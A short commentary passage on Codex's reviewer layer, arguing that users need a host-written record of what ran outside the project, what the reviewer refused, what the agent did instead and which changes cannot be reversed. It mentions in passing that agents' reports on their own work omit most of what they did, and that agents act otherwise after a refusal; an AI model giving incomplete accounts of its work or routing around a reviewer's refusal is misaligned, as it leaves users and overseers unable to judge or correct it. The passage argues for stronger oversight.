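Users need to know how an arrangement is working to decide sensibly whether to withdraw from it. A user who is never told what the reviewer approved will probably assume all is well. Codex keeps transcripts of its reviewer's sessions by default, and OpenAI suggests asking Codex to analyse them before changing the policy. This is convenient, but agents' reports on their own work leave out most of what they did. A short record written by the host program would be more reliable. It would list what ran outside the project, what the reviewer refused, what the agent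 did instead and which changes the user can no longer reverse.
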